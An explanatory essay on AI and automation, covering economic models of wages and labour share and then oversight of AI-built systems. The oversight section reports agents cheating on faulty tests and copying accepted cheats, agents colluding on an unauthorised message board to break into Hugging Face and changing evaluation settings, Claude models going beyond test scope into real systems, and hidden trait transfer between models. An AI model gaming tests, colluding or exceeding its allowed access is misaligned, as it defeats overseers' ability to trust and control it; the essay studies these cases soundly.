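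If they are right, companies have a problem that won't show up in employment figures for years. Beginners used to learn to judge code partly by writing the simple parts that agents now write. A company that hires only senior developers saves money on training, but the people it wants to hire in ten years will have to be trained by someone else.

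## What happens to wages and work if machines can do every job?

People could probably still find work, but it might not pay enough to live on. Economists who have modelled an economy where machines can do every job mostly expect wages to become a very small share of national income. They disagree about whether wages themselves would fall, and about whether machines will ever be able to do every job.

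Until now, automation has left people with work to do. Programmers, for instance, write less code than they used to and spend more time directing AI agents. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains this pattern by treating the economy as a list of tasks divided between people and machines.

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). The task also gets cheaper, so the economy grows and needs more of the work that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, which gives workers back some of what they lost (the reinstatement effect).

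Suppose spending is spread evenly across 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is then 60%. If machines take over ten of those tasks, it drops to 50%, and total wages fall unless the economy grows by at least 20%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces won't bring that much growth. But if 20 new tasks then appear and people do all of them, people do 70 of 120 tasks and the labour share rises to 58%.

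In the United States, this recovery was weakening well before language models. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth to three changes: automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing; the creation of new tasks for workers did less to offset those losses; and productivity grew more slowly.

New tasks help workers only if people can do some of them better or more cheaply than machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that there will always be such tasks. It breaks jobs down into very small steps that don't change over time. Prompt engineering was a new job, but its steps, such as deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it, are all old. A machine that could already do every small step could do any new job as soon as it appeared.

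Economists had similar doubts long before AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He saw this as a temporary problem of adjustment. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief was less hopeful. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared workers to farm horses, whose role shrank until tractors had replaced them all.

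Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. If a farm brings in the same harvest with ten horses instead of a hundred, the harvest per horse rises tenfold even as horses are becoming useless. High output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade theory offers some hope even if machines are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes every product more efficiently, as long as its lead is bigger in some products than in others. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

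Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 designs in an hour, and a person can write 2 reports or make 1 design. Each design takes the machine six minutes, in which it could have written 10 reports. The person gives up only 2 reports to make a design, so an employer has a reason to hire the person to make designs.

But a design saves only a tenth of a machine-hour, so no employer will pay more for it than that machine time costs. If a machine-hour costs $500, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $1, they can earn up to 10 cents. Under this argument, the person can find work at some wage, but that wage may not cover food and rent.

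An hourly wage of ten cents would go further than it does today, because it would buy 10 machine-written reports, five times what the person could write in that hour. If machines could make everything people need, living would get cheaper as wages fell. The danger is that machines can't make more of some things, such as land. If the owners of data centres bid up its price, a worker who could afford plenty of reports might still be unable to pay the rent. Horses kept their comparative advantage too, but on most farms their work stopped being worth the cost of feeding them.

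### Wages set by the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out how this argument changes as the economy grows. He assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that machines could do all human work, including physical work, given enough compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are food production, energy production and scientific research. All other work is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

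Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, so comparative advantage won't reserve any type of it exclusively for people. Suppose designs are a bottleneck and only people make them. As machines produce more reports, designs become scarce and their price rises. Once a design sells for more than the cost of a tenth of a machine-hour, it pays to have machines make designs too. People can still make them, but the cost of using a machine now limits the price.

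A worker who competes with machines in this way then earns

wage = A × c

Here c is the compute needed to replace the person's work, and A is what one unit of compute adds to the economy's output. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise a machine would do the job.

Wages that follow this formula stop growing with the economy. Suppose wages total $60 billion and income from compute totals $40 billion. If the amount of compute grows a hundredfold and each unit earns the same as before, income from compute rises to $4,000 billion while wages stay at $60 billion. Labour's share of total income falls from 60% to about 1.5%.

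By Restrepo's figures, it could take decades for computers to have enough capacity to do all human work. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much capacity as those computers. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to catch up, which would take roughly 33 to 46 years at one doubling every two years. This estimate assumes that replacing a worker takes as much compute as a brain uses. If it takes a thousandth as much, the wait is about 20 years shorter.

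Restrepo doesn't expect workers as a group to become poorer. If some of them cut themselves off and carried on as they had before AGI, they would produce as much as they used to, so they would have no reason to accept less from the new economy. This argument is about total wages, and individual workers could still lose a lot. It also fails if the group would need land or energy that has become more expensive, although Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

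Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated because there are better uses for compute. Fortune (2026) instead reported this as his conclusion about most human work.

### Could wages collapse?

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level keeps rising. As it rises, workers crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. But investors also build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. Wages rise or fall depending on which process is faster.

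| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A little more each year, but never everything | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

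With the values Korinek and Suh chose, a collapse removes nearly two-thirds of the starting wage, leaving what a person could produce without any machines. This helps explain why their result looks so different from Restrepo's, whose comparison starts from an economy with no compute. Korinek and Suh's workers start out well paid because the owners of machines and factories need people to make full use of them, a need that full automation ends.

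If the model includes AI speeding up research, better technology can eventually raise wages again after a collapse. If it includes a resource that production needs and that is in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. When that resource accounts for a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, doubts that machines are anywhere near doing every job. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it changes by the average saving on each. For example, if AI makes 5% of the economy's work 11% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.55%. He expects a gain of about that size over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He accepts that something close to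 AGI could bring huge gains, but thinks current models still do too many parts of real jobs badly.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but its inputs come from studies of earlier AI systems and may be out of date, since agents can now do much longer tasks. The deeper disagreement is about how much work machines will be able to do. Acemoglu expects them to take over about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, while Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh in their AGI scenarios, assume that machines can do all of them.

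### Three versions of 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested several assumptions between these extremes in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They modelled the United States in 2030 under three scenarios, which they don't present as predictions.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| National output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
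| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, electricians and builders do well largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The average wage in that scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI, but 9.2% lower if investors are much slower to supply more capital.

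Anthropic has a stake in this research because its institute published these scenarios and Restrepo sits on its economic advisory council. But the formulas are public, so anyone can rerun the scenarios with other numbers.

We can't determine from current data which scenario the economy is in. Korinek and colleagues note that small effects so far would fit either a modest change or the beginning of an extreme one. Workers' share of US income was at a record low in September 2026, but Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites an economist who thinks the country's recent productivity gains predate AI. Alex Imas, however, sees signs of AI in the latest figures in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

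Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that American companies more exposed to AI agents later advertised fewer jobs, mainly below senior level. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, postings grew 4.7% less in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent. He measured exposure by how a company's share returns moved with the use of agents, so his figures partly reflect what investors expected.

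### What could keep human work scarce

Customers may sometimes want a person to do a job even when a machine could. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If people always spent 20% of their income on such human work, labour's share of income would stay at about 20% or more, and wages would grow with the economy.

Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human for many jobs. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could see an AI that was as good as the best therapists in the world, always available and never tired. He may be right about therapy and medicine, where people mainly want to get better. But the audience at a football match wants to see what people can do. It is very hard to guess how much people would spend on human work of this kind, or whether they could always tell that a person had done it.

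Robots may also lag behind software. Walking over rough ground feels easy to people but takes a lot of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy whose output is

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where C is mental work, P is physical work and A is the level of technology. If machines can never do some essential physical task, the labour share settles at β. With β at 0.3, workers would keep 30% of national income however much software there was. This formula assumes that physical work always earns the same share of income, which may not hold. And if robots are merely late, workers lose their share when robots arrive.

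*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is people's ability to check what AI agents produce, which would keep some human work valuable. But checking is also a task, and under Restrepo's assumptions machines could do it. The argument therefore holds only if there is some further reason why a person must do the checking.

Expensive compute would protect workers more simply, as it protected the designer who earned $50 an hour. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of compute holds automation back, people change tasks gradually and total wages keep rising. When compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, a new program can suddenly eliminate the extra pay for a skill. Korinek and Suh expect scarce compute to be very profitable until companies have built enough of it. A chip shortage might therefore protect wages for years, but probably not permanently.

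Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, starting from the scenario with AGI in 20 years. The government does nothing until year 14, then slows automation, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced. Workers could be much richer if they let the machines do the work and received part of the proceeds.

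### Who would own the machines?

Most working families live mainly on wages. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) points out that this arrangement suited a particular period. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and workers earned barely enough to survive. Labour then became the scarce factor, and average pay rose to about 20 times that level. Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep this special role after AGI.

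How much redistribution would be needed depends on the aim. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60. After automation, its income is $400, but wages have fallen to $20 and owners receive $380. Keeping workers from becoming poorer would mean giving them back the $40 they lost, or about 11% of the owners' income. Restoring their 60% share of the larger economy would take $220, or about 58% of the owners' income.

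Even the smaller aim would be politically difficult. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the government would have to transfer about 9% of national output to keep office and professional workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues know of no transfer on that scale in response to new technology, and note that people who lost out in the past mostly received no compensation.

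One of the two ways Restrepo mentions of spreading the income from compute is a universal income, which pays everyone a regular sum. A government could fund it through taxes, but would have to keep collecting them from owners who may be able to move their business elsewhere. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) recommends a basic income or progressive taxes on AGI, partly so that people can still afford things.

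The other way is to treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Citizens might own part of the data centres through a public fund and receive dividends. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment has mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years, so a fund that replaced wages would have to own far more of the economy. People in countries without data centres or AI companies would also need a claim on the income, because their own governments would have little to tax.

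More familiar policies make sense if change is slower. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on employers' power over workers and recommends strengthening workers' bargaining position. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted help over sweeping intervention. Both approaches work best while employers still need people; a strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines the next day.

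Leontief wanted people to share the remaining work by working shorter hours. The average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but then stopped falling. He also proposed government policies to keep family incomes rising, and thought people could win them because, unlike horses, they can vote. Votes may offer less protection, though, if governments stop depending on people's labour.

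History doesn't suggest that the gains will spread without a political decision. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that since the 1980s, most productivity gains have gone to people who were already well off. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to study AI's likely effects and prepare for them. Acemoglu also signed, despite his low estimate.

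### Would people miss being needed?

Money wouldn't solve every problem. Restrepo points out that work has also given people the sense that others would miss them. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI our stopping would hardly make a difference.

This is true of workers as a group, but most individual workers are already replaceable. When an accountant resigns, the company hires another one. AGI would take away the knowledge that a person has to do the job.

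The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for many people and getting worse, because employers have too much control over their lives and jobs have become less secure. He accepts that automation could also cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. In response, he proposes a life built largely around games, broadly defined to include any activity where people choose to overcome obstacles they could have avoided. For example, climbing a mountain is worthwhile even if a helicopter could take you to the top.

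In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue that work gives people four things besides pay: excellence at something, a contribution to society, community and recognition. Games can supply most of these. A chess club has skilled players, friendships and trophies, even though computers have played better than any human for decades. But winning a chess tournament doesn't contribute to society in the way that feeding people or curing a disease does.

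Danaher's defenders can answer that a job a machine could do just as well doesn't supply this contribution either. Paying people to do unnecessary work would keep them busy without making anyone need them. That is a good argument against inventing jobs, but the loss may still be large.

People would still need each other in some ways even if machines could do every job. Children want their own parents, and friends want each other's company. This would help people with close relationships more than people who now find most of their company and recognition at work. Many retired people live happily without doing work that others need, but they can remember years when others relied on what they did, and people born after full automation would have no such memories.

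## Can people check and stop systems that other systems build?

People can still check and stop the systems that AI helps to build, but they increasingly rely on other AI systems to do the checking. This works fairly well for mistakes that someone has thought to look for, but less well for faults that the checking system shares or that nobody expected.

A person can step in at five points:

| What a person can do | What changes when machines do the building |
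|---|---|
| Set the goal | Agents settle most of the smaller questions along the way |
| Review the code | Agents write it faster than people can read it |
| Test the result | Agents can cheat on a test, or behave differently because they recognise it |
| Watch the running system | It produces far more records than people can read |
| Stop it | Somebody has to notice in time that it needs stopping |

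People have kept the most control over goals. But a company that asks its agents for a cheaper model leaves them to decide which data to drop, which experiments to run and which results to believe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each company keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take without a person's approval. Without such a list, a company could hand over important decisions one at a time without noticing.

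### More code than people can read

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that its engineers add about eight times as much code as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take 40 hours. The company can write less code, review it less carefully, or have a machine help with the review.

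Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

All of these bugs had got past the checks used at the time, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, though two-thirds would still have got through. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test mostly measured how well Claude finds human mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, and a model may overlook the same problems when it reviews code as when it writes it.

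Suppose a program has 90 serious bugs and a reviewer catches a third of them, leaving 60. A second reviewer who is equally good but notices different things will catch a third of those, leaving 40. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may find the same 30 bugs again and leave all 60, in which case its approval makes the program seem safer even though no more bugs have been caught.

Still, a model can catch its own misbehaviour when the rule is clear. In one of Vaid's experiments, the same OpenAI model wrote and reviewed the programs, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the reviewer was looking for a particular kind of trick, and nobody can write such a clear rule against every way a program might be harmful.

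Chan and colleagues propose a tougher test of a company's checks, which is to tell an AI system to sabotage some research in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and count how often the reviewers catch it. This would show whether the checks can catch deliberate sabotage, but not whether a model would attempt it unasked.

People may also get worse at reviewing code as they write less of it themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

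### What one model can pass to another

Companies train new models partly on text that older models have written, so a fault in one model could reach its successors. The obvious precaution is to check the text and remove anything bad, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can fail. They called the effect "subliminal learning". The experiment goes like this:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
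2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train a "student" model on the numbers that remain.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although no cats appeared in its training data.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. The model outputs the number u × v, and its liking for cats equals u. The teacher and the student both start with u = 1 and v = 1. Training the teacher to like cats more raises its u to 2, so its output also rises to 2. The student then trains only to output 2. Gradient descent raises both of its weights together until each is about 1.41, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. This raises the student's liking for cats from 1 to about 1.41.

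Suppose the student starts with u = −1 and v = −1 instead. It produces the same number as before, because −1 × −1 = 1. But when it learns to produce a 2, both weights move to about −1.41, and its preference for cats decreases. The same training data has the opposite effect because the student started with different weights.

Cloud and colleagues found a similar condition in real models. The teacher's trait passed to the student when both had started from the same weights, but generally not otherwise. Hidden traits are therefore unlikely to come from an unrelated company's model and more likely to come from a new version of the same model.

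The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 lists of numbers each time. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after learning from a teacher model that favored wolves. But when they left the opening instruction used in training out of the test, the figure was about 13%.

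LoRA, which Nief and colleagues mention in their title, is a low-compute training method that keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

This makes subliminal learning less alarming for companies that retrain whole models, but the evidence is incomplete. Nief and colleagues couldn't check Cloud and colleagues' strongest and most consistent results, which came from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works. Most of this research is also about harmless preferences for animals, such as a liking for wolves. If a habit of cheating could be passed on in the same way, inspecting the training data wouldn't reveal it, so a developer would have to test the finished model.

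### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another without training, by reading each other's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

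Agents likely copied the cheat for two reasons. The label may have acted as permission, and the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest programs couldn't. Vaid separated these by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied the cheat when the file was labelled "accepted". When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. So permission matters, but agents often copy a method that works even without it.

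Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, as instructed. Cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The experiments also suggest some remedies:

- **Warn early.** When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label yet, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.
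- **Start fresh.** After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% did, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.
- **Keep some tests hidden.** Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models may rank differently elsewhere.

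Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task had one faulty test that made it impossible to succeed honestly. Ordinary work is rarely that frustrating. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Watching the agents, and knowing when to stop them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI said that five agents also got into its own research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

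The behaviour seems to have spread from agent to agent, as in Vaid's networks, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is cautious about how strong this influence was. An agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. There is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

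Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. Its paper *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

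In four other cases, Claude models got into outside companies' systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the cases. That search missed some records, and in August the company found the fourth case, which had happened in January.

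Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A simple program picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one record a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish all 9.2 million. People could not practically have done this review themselves, so they have to trust Claude's judgement about what Claude did.

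The fourth incident also illustrates Wiener's point about off switches. Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment in January, but nobody knew there was a reason to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after an AI system has acted from measures that can block an action before it does damage, such as sealed-off test environments, reviews of code changes and filters for dangerous actions. Blocking gives people more control, but each block can interrupt legitimate work, so a company in a hurry has a reason to use few of them.

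A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded its weights. Some open models can already copy themselves to a new machine when told to.

### How safe do outsiders think this is?

METR judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

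If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, they become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's own claims are fairly modest. It argues in its report that a model is very unlikely to have hidden, severe misalignment that affects everything it does. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, in which Claude is one of the systems assessed.

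The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had access only to Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had been more critical of an earlier report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers February 2026, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

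### Could machines make the checking better?

AI might also improve oversight faster than it increases the need for oversight. An agent leaves a detailed record of its work, and a company can monitor it continuously, which few people would accept for themselves. If agents write the code, researchers could have more time to check it, unless the company uses that time to build faster.

Agents can do some of the safety research too. In the weak-supervisor project described earlier, Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers. Such methods don't yet work reliably on the largest models. If they did, people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

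Chan and colleagues think automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is hard to score. A model that has become more honest can look the same as one that has become better at hiding its misbehaviour.

Anthropic thinks that if people hand safety research to AI, models might find solutions that people have missed, or might even be wise enough to halt development themselves. But it also thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could grow as they build their successors.

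Machine-checked proofs can be verified without trusting their author. Somebody writes down a precise property, such as "this program never charges a negative fare", and an AI system writes a proof that the property holds for every possible input. A simple program called a proof checker then verifies each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, whether a person or a misaligned model wrote it. People have to trust only the checker and the statement of the property, and both can be short enough to read.

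Proofs are probably the best answer to the review bottleneck for properties that people can define exactly. For example, a company could require a proof that an agent's code can never write to certain files. But a proof covers only the property it states, so a taxi program proven never to charge a negative fare could still overcharge everyone. Nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" as a mathematical statement about billions of weights, so proofs are much better at securing the software around a model than at showing that the model itself is trustworthy.

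### Measuring how much people have handed over

A government can't easily regulate the automation of AI research if it doesn't know how much is happening. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including:

- how researchers spend their time
- how much a company spends on compute compared with staff
- how much AI contributes to major decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the company's research

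They are most interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. No single number measures this gap, so they recommend interpreting the measures together. If AI systems make more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in their work, the gap is probably growing.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

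Another approach is to put outsiders inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

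Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto. But the evaluators still need Anthropic's permission to be there, whereas a bank can't make its regulator leave. METR's staff can tell the public their main conclusions, which is useful, but they can't order Anthropic to act on them.

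### Would a waiting period slow things down?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and outlined a proposed law in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

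If a company needs 180 days to turn one model into a better one, and work on the successor stops during the wait, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 8% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50% longer. If AI reduced the 180 days to 30, the company could complete 12 cycles a year with no wait, about 8 with a 14-day wait and 3 with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow development proportionally more in the situation people fear most, where each model quickly builds the next.

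In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. A rule about new models would also miss some kinds of self-improvement. AIDE², for instance, became a better research agent by rewriting its own code while the language model inside it stayed the same.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors haven't stopped.

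Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. But his company, Anthropic, said in June that it expected to slow down or stop if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Nobody has a way to verify a pause in AI development yet. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that also have ordinary uses. A developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. The countries involved would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but Anthropic points out that their inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

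### What is law and what isn't

As of early December 2026, no US federal law limits the use of AI to build AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
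| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company can release an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| Anthropic's speed limit | A wait of 14 days | Voluntary, in use |
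| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, in use |
| Outside safety auditors | Leading developers have to hire them | White House deadline of 31 December |
| EU code of practice | Companies assess and reduce the risk of losing control | In use |

The European code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Uuk and colleagues note that it lists loss of control as one of four risks companies must assess. Requiring companies to assess a risk is much weaker than requiring them to wait or ask for approval.

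Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. By mid-September, 11 had passed a House committee but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no progress on the kill switch bill, a ban on superintelligence or a third bill about AI safety.

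A state may act first. On 8 December, a California senator introduced SB 27, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers could use for AI research. For a set period after training a new model, developers could use it only for further training, testing, customers and safety work, and not to speed up their own research. The compute limit would cover agents that rewrite their own code, which a waiting period alone would miss. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

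David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cool response to the plan outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford audits and lawyers whose cost might ruin a small competitor, and Anthropic would benefit if its own practices became the legal standard.

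The objection applies better to some measures than to others. Licences and audits have fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. A speed limit that covers only the most advanced models would mostly restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals, and would give smaller companies time to catch up. It would therefore be a poor way to protect a lead, although the leading companies might welcome a rule that freed them from racing one another.

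## Could machines take over from human beings altogether?

Machines couldn't replace people today, because people still make the machines' chips, run their power stations and repair nearly everything they use. Later machines might not need this help. People who worry about being replaced have described three ways it could happen: machines could evolve into competitors, institutions could gradually stop needing people, or machines could push people aside by force or neglect.

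### Do AI systems evolve?

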